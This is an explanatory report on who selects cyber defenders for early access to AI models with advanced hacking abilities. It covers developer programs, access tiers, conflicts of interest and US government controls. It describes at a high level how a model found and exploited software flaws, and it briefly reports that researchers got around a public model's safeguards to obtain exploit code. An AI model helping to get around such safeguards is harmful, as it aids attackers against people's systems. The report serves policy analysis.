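# Who Decides Which Cyber Defenders Get Early Access to Advanced AI

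## What early access is and what has to be decided

In cybersecurity, early access means using an AI model, or its full cyber abilities, before or without a public release. The practice became important in 2026, when AI models became able to outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, two US AI developers, gave their strongest cyber abilities first to selected "cyber defenders", the people and organizations that protect computer systems or software. Anthropic's program, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 and gives chosen organizations access to its Mythos models. OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February and gives verified defenders access to models that refuse fewer security requests.

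The selecting body is the person or institution that decides which defenders get early access. So far, the developers have mostly made this decision, with the US government taking a growing part. Other proposals would give the decision to national governments or to a clearinghouse shared by many parties, or would use published rules that leave little room for discretion.

### How a model finds a flaw

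A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to crash a system, steal data or take control. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, to search for zero-days. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated, offline system and asked the model, in roughly those words, to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that handles raw data from the internet or checks users' identities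 might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then worked through the files, starting with the most promising. Each copy read the code, guessed what might go wrong and ran the program to test the guess, repeating this until it either reported no bug or wrote up a bug with a working demonstration. Another copy reviewed the reports and threw out the trivial ones. Human specialists checked the most serious findings before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

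One search of this kind found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

A report with a working demonstration of a flaw gives a maintainer what they need to fix it, but also gives an attacker most of what they need to exploit it. People in the field therefore call these abilities dual-use, meaning useful for both defense and attack. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attributed the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. In their test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos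 Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

The purpose of a request is often unclear from its wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to patch the code or attack it. AI developers have therefore started to consider who is asking as well as what they ask, so they now have to choose who gets access.

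### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, attributes the decision largely to the model's cyber skills. Anthropic instead offered the model to organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for managing severe risks from its models, did not require it to withhold the model.

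A head start would let defenders repair the most important software before other developers have comparable models. Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser, but people still had to check and fix what it found. When Anthropic made the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without protections. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, which feed a program masses of random input to make it crash. They thought attackers could gain more in the short run if developers released models carelessly.

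The other obstacle was the lack of good enough safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or running a separate filter that blocks risky requests. As late as June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for general release of Mythos-level cyber abilities. A week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, with a blunt safeguard that passes risky security questions to an older model and also turns away some legitimate security work.

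Most of the evidence for withholding the model came from the company that sells it. Anthropic could not publish the details outsiders needed to check its figures because so many of the flaws were still unpatched. It instead published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will later let anyone confirm which documents it held in April. Anthropic also had a commercial motive. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that selective access lets both companies earn money from their models' hacking abilities while keeping those abilities away from attackers. The concrete findings are harder to dismiss, since maintainers accepted and patched the OpenBSD flaw and others like it. It is much more debatable how long a head start defenders needed and whether a small group was the right one to receive it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of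 cyber defense* (2026), published a week after the Mythos announcement, rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but OpenAI began by limiting its most permissive model to vetted users.

### Four decisions in one

A body that selects defenders for early access has to decide which categories of party qualify, which organizations within them get in, what those organizations may do with the model, and who can take access away. Anthropic's current rules, in the December version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, show how much depends on each decision.

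The categories come in three tiers. Defense Access is open to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) and individual researchers. Red Team Access is for organizations that carry out authorized attacks to test a system's defenses. Specialized Access covers the riskiest authorized testing, on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Operating a power grid does not in itself qualify a company for the top tier. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also promised more caution toward organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

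An applicant that fits a category can still be rejected. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation must have been a registered business for at least a year. It must also have public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and either a recent sample of its work or a client reference. Anthropic then decides whether to admit the applicant, and it reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government.

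The terms of use can greatly affect how useful admission is. By default, Anthropic keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and it caps the number of users at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Many security firms apply specifically to use the model for their clients, but approval covers only work on an organization's own systems, and a firm needs separate approval for each client service.

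Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The US government can also restrict access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that a US export-control order in June led the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including those it had approved itself.

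One institution need not make all four decisions. For instance, a government could define the categories and leave admissions to an industry body. Two kinds of existing institution are obvious candidates for part of the work. A computer emergency response team (CERT, also called a CSIRT) coordinates responses to security incidents and flaws, often for a whole country. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership body through which an industry shares threat information.

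### Using the model or receiving its results

Defenders can benefit from a model without having direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the risk is greatest when a user has direct access and can steer the model toward harm, and much lower when the user receives only a specific result, such as a patch or a security alert. Since August, Anthropic's Claude Security has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' own code. It returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix.

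Anthropic's rules for outside companies follow the same logic. A security firm may apply to run the model for its customers and give them finished work that its staff have reviewed. It may also apply to sell a defensive product that runs the model in the background, where customers cannot direct it. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

If most defenders need only results, a selecting body can serve far more of them and vet them less strictly. Checks on customers still matter, because a list of flaws is dangerous if the customer stole the code. Customers also get only what the intermediary company chooses to offer, so it matters which companies are selected for that role.

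### What exclusion costs

Organizations without access take longer to find and fix flaws. Once a patch is published, attackers can study it to work out what flaw it fixes and exploit that flaw before others install the patch. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only a flaw's public identifier and a pointer to the corrected code, and it built a working exploit with no human help. This used to take skilled researchers days or weeks, but in one case the model did it in under a day for less than $2,000. Glasswing partners, meanwhile, use the model to write patches and to check new software before release. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

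Defenders without early access can still use AI to find flaws. Carlini and colleagues found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6, a model that anyone could use, and Anthropic still lets all users search their own source code for vulnerabilities. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most cyber work. Outsiders may therefore find suspected flaws but be unable to use the model to prove that they are real, and that proof helps decide which ones to fix first.

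Early access also helps an organization less if it lacks the staff to act on what the model finds. By June the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Early access also has commercial stakes. Glasswing's launch partners include Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, all of which sell security products, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the program's participants. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. In June, Axios was still waiting to see whether participants would build products that outsiders could not match. Anthropic had admitted roughly 200 organizations by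 then, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

### Four applicants

Four hypothetical applicants show how differently the same rules can fall:

- A rural hospital in the United States provides an essential service with a tiny IT staff. Other companies wrote nearly all of its software, so it cannot fix the code itself. Prompt patches and alerts would help it far more than direct use of a model.
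- A volunteer maintains a code library that thousands of products embed. A flaw there could reach more people than a flaw in most companies' products, yet the volunteer has no employer, budget or security certificate. Under Anthropic's rules an individual can apply only for Defense Access and must prove their identity with a government photo ID.
- A small security firm tests banks and utilities in a country that is neither a US ally nor an adversary. It may be skilled and honest, but a selecting body in the United States will find it hard to check, and the firm's own government might force it to share what it has. Anthropic lists both concerns among its possible reasons for refusal.
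- A security vendor competes directly with an existing partner. It can easily show that it does defensive work. The doubt is about the selecting body, which may have business ties to the vendor's rival.

### Chronology, February to December 2026

- February 5: OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot.
- February 24: Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally.
- April 7: Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with 11 named partners and more than 40 other organizations.
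- April 14: OpenAI announced the expansion of its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.
- May 7: OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- June 2: Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Glasswing.
- June 2: President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* explains, set up voluntary government review of powerful models before release.
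- June 9: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5 to existing Mythos Preview users.
- June 12: the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone.
- Later in June: the department authorized release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
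- June 30: the department ended the controls, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records.
- July: the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found with AI.
- August: the US government completed the federal framework, an unpublished arrangement for reviewing, before release, models that a classified test has shown to have advanced cyber abilities.
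- August 21: Anthropic made Mythos 5 scans available through Claude Security.
- October 6: Anthropic introduced its three access tiers and assigned existing Glasswing members to the highest.
- October 8: Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects and started a program for critical infrastructure.
- By December 2: Anthropic had begun accepting applications for defensive products that run on its models in the background.
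- December 15: Anthropic's stricter login requirements for Defense Access are due to take effect.

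## The case for letting AI developers choose

In April 2026, nobody but the developer was ready to choose who got early access. Anthropic considered its model, Mythos Preview, too dangerous to release, and President Trump did not order a review process for such models until June. Some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. Waiting for a public institution to choose would have used up much of the defenders' head start, which Anthropic expected to be short.

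That explains only why a developer made the first choice. The case for letting developers keep choosing is that they know the model, can act fast, can watch how people use it and will take the blame if something goes wrong.

### What developers can do that others can't

A developer sees what its model can do before anyone else, and can measure how each safeguard limits it. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of cyber skills, at different levels of access. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the public safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt, and the Defense Access safeguards blocked 46. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. An outside body would need the developer's help to run such a test, and could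 not adjust the safeguards itself.

This kind of knowledge is much more useful for setting the terms of use than for choosing organizations. Whether a hospital network matters more than a code library depends on who relies on each, and an AI company has no special insight into that.

Developers can also decide quickly. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand is currently slowing Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Its broader policy has also changed quickly. It released a public version of the model less than three months after announcing the restricted one, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Outsiders had little time to examine either decision.

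The strongest argument is probably that developers control access to their models. Customers reach the model through Anthropic or a cloud company, so Anthropic can keep records of what they ask, have people review suspicious activity and cut off access. A government or an industry committee could draw up a list of defenders, but it would still need the developer to enforce it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the newest Mythos model, the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default. This control has gaps, however. Some customers have an exemption from data retention, and Anthropic asks organizations to attest to their own security controls, such as background checks and restrictions on outgoing network traffic.

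Finally, a developer has a good reason to vet carefully, because customers and regulators would blame it if an organization it admitted used the model for an attack or let someone steal its login details. But if a hospital suffers a breach after Anthropic turned it down, few people will connect the two events. A developer that worries about blame will therefore tend to favor large, well-known organizations and be too cautious about everyone else.

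### How Anthropic chose its partners

Project Glasswing began with 11 named partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic described the other 40 or so only as organizations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. They could use the model to scan their own software and open-source code.

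On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. It said that the first group had underrepresented several industries, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. In its clearest account of how it was choosing, Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic" and estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

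The 100-million test makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible while admitting few organizations, because one patch from a major software maker protects all of its users. The test also favors organizations that make software over those that only run it, and many of the new partners were companies or nonprofits whose code other organizations depend on. But it measures how much damage an attack could do, not how much early access would help. A company with a billion users may already have hundreds of skilled security staff, while a small supplier whose software reaches 100 million people may have none. The figure applied only to "most" partners, so Anthropic must have admitted some on other grounds.

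Anthropic chose alone until the export controls of June. After that, it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations only once the US government had approved.

On August 21 Anthropic announced that it was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, so that customers would get the model's results without direct access to it. Anthropic argued that this was the fastest way to reach hospitals, utilities and banks, because they already use those products.

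Security companies outside the first group could register their interest in August, but Anthropic was still not reviewing applications for products in October. By early December, it had begun accepting applications for some defensive products. Companies that started working with Anthropic in August therefore had at least several weeks' lead over competitors that had to wait for the application process.

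The October reorganization brought most of this under published rules. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) explains that Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted teams fewer blocks on its less powerful models. New applicants for Specialized Access, the top tier, must now show that they have authority to test critical systems and must list the work that Red Team Access doesn't allow. But the roughly 200 existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic had chosen largely by unpublished criteria, moved into that tier without needing new approval for current models.

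All three tiers have included Mythos 5.2 since November, so they now differ in their safeguards rather than in the model. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and $40 per million output tokens, down from the $25 and $125 it charged for Mythos Preview once a participant's free credits ran out.

### What Anthropic has not published

Outsiders can now read the rules for new applicants, including five broad reasons why Anthropic may refuse an organization. They still can't check how it chose the Glasswing partners, because Anthropic has not published:

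- the names of most participants. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name those it added in June. A few names came out in other ways. Anthropic mentioned Cloudflare in its May results, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026);
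- how it picked the 11 launch partners over similar companies;
- how it estimated the number of people an attack would affect, and what it accepted in place of the 100-million figure;
- which organizations it turned down, how many there were and why.

There is a decent argument for keeping some names secret. Attackers could use a list of organizations with access to a powerful hacking tool to choose whose accounts to steal. But Anthropic could publish the number of refusals, broken down by reason and country, without giving attackers that help.

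### What the partners found

In May Anthropic gave some details about the early total of more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

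The totals have since grown a lot. In October Anthropic reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by then. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far received a high or critical rating. The partners' figure came from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

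Outside checks have been more mixed. VulnCheck, a security company, found that the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws did not add up to the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed, and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. It still considered AI tools very valuable for finding vulnerabilities. One of its researchers, Patrick Garrity, also looked at 300 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited only two, The Hacker News reported. His count does not show whether maintainers patched the rest in time, which would be a success for the program, or whether most of them were never much use to attackers.

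Even if every figure is right, the results don't show that Anthropic chose the right partners. The model finds serious flaws in almost any software it scans. When Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, the model reported 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real. Almost any 50 large software makers would probably have produced an impressive total. The total also depends on how much code a partner has and how long it spends searching.

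Judging the selection would require comparing the partners with similar organizations that Anthropic left out, to see how much risk each group could have removed with the same access. Nobody has published such a comparison, and outsiders can't attempt one without the names.

The speed of patching is better evidence. By May 22, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Businesses using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a weaker model. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. This supports giving early access to organizations that can repair their own software and send the fix to users, but it doesn't show which of those organizations should come first.

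### Conflicts of interest

At least five of the 11 launch partners now have a financial interest in how well Anthropic does. After Anthropic's planned initial public offering (IPO), Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft and NVIDIA have also invested. Broadcom is tied to Anthropic through debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent and carry compounding interest.

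Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so they can earn money when other participants use Mythos. Participants become paying customers when their credits run out. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* called the program Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat", meaning that it would tie major institutions to the company's tools and make it hard for rivals to win them over. That is a trade publication's opinion, but the timing gives it some support, because a company about to sell shares benefits from having famous partners. Anthropic disclosed a confidential draft of its IPO papers around the time of the June expansion, and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on October 26.

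A different problem is that early access may help security vendors against their competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in April that news of Mythos had rattled the cybersecurity industry and moved the shares of companies including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks became launch partners. Zscaler was not on the public list, though it could have been an unnamed participant. Vendors can also use their admission as advertising. Elisity, which sells software for dividing networks into small isolated zones, announced that it was the first vendor of its kind to disclose its participation in the Cyber Verification Program.

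A partner's interests can also conflict with Anthropic's. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban*, Amazon warned the US government about security risks in the Mythos-class models before the June restrictions. Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and a partner, and it sells competing AI products. TweakTown is a minor outlet, and its report is less certain than the ownership figures. If the report is right, it weakens the idea that investors on the partner list simply do what is good for Anthropic.

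None of this proves favoritism. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the world's computing, and a neutral committee that ranked companies by reach would very likely have picked all three. But a biased process would have produced nearly the same list of famous names. Any bias would be easier to see in the less obvious choices, such as which mid-sized security vendors got in, and Anthropic has not disclosed those names.

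Anthropic's accountability also matters. Amazon's and Google's shares would generally carry no votes, which limits what they could demand. EconoTimes reported that an entity called Founder LLC would hold 50.1% of the voting power after the IPO. Excluded defenders and the people who depend on their software have no say. An organization that Anthropic turns down may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also reviews the new application.

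### How the developers reply

Anthropic's main announcements about Glasswing, from April to August, do not discuss its financial ties to partners. The company came closest to a reply in April, when it called Glasswing "a starting point", wrote that no one organization could solve these problems alone, and suggested that an independent third-party body might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. It did not say that this body should choose who gets access, and it set no date.

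Anthropic's actions are better evidence against the charge of favoritism than its statements are. It expanded Glasswing fourfold in two months and offered partners' scanning tools to other customers' security teams on request. In October it published rules that let applicants with no ties to the company apply. A company that wanted to preserve its partners' advantage would have had little reason to take these steps. Still, Anthropic decided when to take each one, and timing matters a great deal when the head start is short.

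OpenAI has expressed doubts about developers deciding alone. One of its executives told Politico that "[w]e don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally", as quoted in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. The executive was arguing for mandatory government evaluation of advanced models, so the remark may have been more about when to release a model than about which defenders get it first. The article is cynical about such proposals, arguing that large developers gain the state's legitimacy by cooperating with it, while helping to write rules that keep smaller competitors out. OpenAI still does the vetting for its own Trusted Access for Cyber.

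### Which of the four applicants would get in

Three of the four hypothetical applicants probably would not have been among the first 50 or so organizations to get access in April. The volunteer might have been, if the library was important enough. Under the current rules, most of the four have a good chance of getting some access.

The rural hospital would probably get Defense Access, since operators of critical infrastructure qualify and the security requirements are modest. It would need to use multi-factor authentication (a login that requires more than a password) and replace its access keys at least every seven days. A security product that runs Mythos in the background would still suit it better.

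The volunteer would probably get in too, as an individual open-source maintainer. But Anthropic doesn't offer the program on its free plan, and Mythos costs extra on its cheapest paid plan, so the cost could deter an unpaid maintainer.

The security firm in a non-allied country has the weakest prospects. It needs Red Team Access for its main work. It could prove its skill with a recent credit for finding a flaw or with membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Anthropic could accept that evidence and still refuse because of the country the firm works in, and the firm can't do anything about that.

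The competing vendor would probably get Defense Access for its own code within days. Whether it could sell a product built on Mythos is less certain, because Anthropic approves each product separately and the vendor's rival may have been working on one since August.

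## The case for letting national governments choose

The main argument for letting national governments choose who gets early access is that excluded defenders and the people who depend on them would have some say in the decision, which they lack when Anthropic chooses. Officials who admitted every large bank but no hospitals would have to explain themselves to legislators, and voters could eventually replace the politicians in charge.

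Governments also know things about attackers that developers don't. An intelligence agency may know from classified sources that foreign hackers are already inside a water utility's network, and it may not be allowed to tell Anthropic. That knowledge would help a government decide who needs the model most.

Many governments have done similar vetting for decades. Before they license the export of certain dual-use goods, they check who the buyer is and how the buyer plans to use them. Governments can prosecute a buyer who lies, while a developer can do little more than cut off access. A government could also set one standard for every developer in its country, so that a hospital wouldn't have to apply to Anthropic and OpenAI separately.

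Developers accept part of this case. In June, Anthropic wrote that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", so long as it used a fair and transparent process set out in law (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The US government influenced access without such a process for the rest of the year.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

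President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after a dispute over an earlier draft. Tillipman (2026) writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly because of phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other technology leaders. One objection was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The version Trump signed 12 days later cut the government's early look at new models from 90 days to 30.

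Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a review system:

- Under section 3(a), they must develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director must first consult other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber agency.
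- Under section 3(b)(i), a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify.
- Under section 3(b)(ii), a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Under section 3(b)(iii), developers and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.
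- Section 3(c) is a disclaimer. Nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models.

The benchmark is probably the best part of the order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that a test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a stronger basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order on AI provided. Keeping the test questions secret also makes sense, because developers could game a public test. Tillipman accepts this but objects that the threshold is secret too, so outsiders cannot tell what a designation means. The NSA director can also designate a model whose developer never asked for a review.

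The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. One example is AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press story. As Just Security pointed out, the order sets no date by which early access must end, so a model could stay with the government and its chosen partners indefinitely.

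The clause on joint selection matters most to defenders and is the vaguest. It does not define a trusted partner, set selection criteria or provide a rule for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government. The law firm A&O Shearman noticed the missing criteria within a day and urged companies to approach agencies "proactively", according to Just Security. Companies that already have contacts in Washington can follow that advice most easily.

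The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including export controls.

### The June export controls

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted.

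Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's account supports TweakTown's main point about Amazon's role, but Anthropic did not explain how the report reached the government.

The technical grounds for the order look weak. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis.

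On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it ended the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. AP noted that Fable 5 had remained unavailable even after the government cleared the more powerful Mythos 5. That order makes some sense, since Mythos 5 was going to a few known organizations and Fable 5 to anyone who signed up.

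The government still had influence after the controls ended. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about restoring access for the remaining Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, with no published deadline or criteria.

It is unclear whether officials had resisted Glasswing's growth before June. In its account, Anthropic describes ten weeks of close work with the government, starting in late April, and mentions no objection to new partners. But Anthropic wrote the account while it still needed the government's cooperation, so it had little reason to air a disagreement. The June 12 order is the earliest clearly documented federal limit on who could use a Mythos model.

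### Who approved the GPT-5.6 customers

On June 26 OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers, whom it did not name. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and blamed the change on a government request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The accounts of who chose those customers, and who would choose the next ones, conflict:

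- OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".
- The AP story in AsiaOne reported that only customers "approved by the Trump administration" could use the model.
- Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as quoted by Park, in *The Federal Gate*.
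- In July, CNBC reported that future releases would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. Its story, reposted as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.
- A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

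Altman's memo is the strongest evidence because he was explaining to OpenAI's own staff how the launch would work and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role. OpenAI's public wording fits the memo, since a company has to share a list of customers before anyone can approve it. The White House official may have been right in a narrow legal sense, because no known law obliged OpenAI to agree to the request. In practice, the government seems to have had a veto over the names, though it is unknown whether it also proposed any.

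The preview was short. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios had reported by July 8 that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. OpenAI had objected to the arrangement on June 26, arguing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

### The unpublished framework

The government completed its framework in early August and went through it with invited companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details, which left other companies and US allies unsure what the framework contained.

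Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only frontier models that are closed, meaning that the developer does not let others download them, and that have state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, fewer employees may use the model, and the developer must keep it in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

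*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models. The exemption is partly practical, because nobody can choose a model's users once anyone can download it. But it limits how much of a head start the government can give its trusted partners. The US government can only select defenders for models whose developers it can influence, and in July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which CNBC judged to have largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

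The reported details did not include how defenders could become trusted partners. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America" but described widespread uncertainty about the program. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favored the big companies that had read the rules, and reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

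This secrecy undermines the main argument for government selection. Voters can't hold officials responsible for a bad choice if they don't know who was chosen or on what grounds. The government has good reasons to hide the benchmark questions and perhaps some partners' names, but publishing the criteria for trusted partners would help attackers very little. Anthropic was more open than the government on this point, since it had published detailed admission rules by October.

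### Where matters stand in December

Anthropic still decides who gets access to models already on the market, with the government reviewing admissions to the top tier. CNBC's prediction that every partner would need federal approval has therefore only partly come true. For new covered models, the unpublished framework calls for joint selection, but the government has not released a list of trusted partners or instructions for applying.

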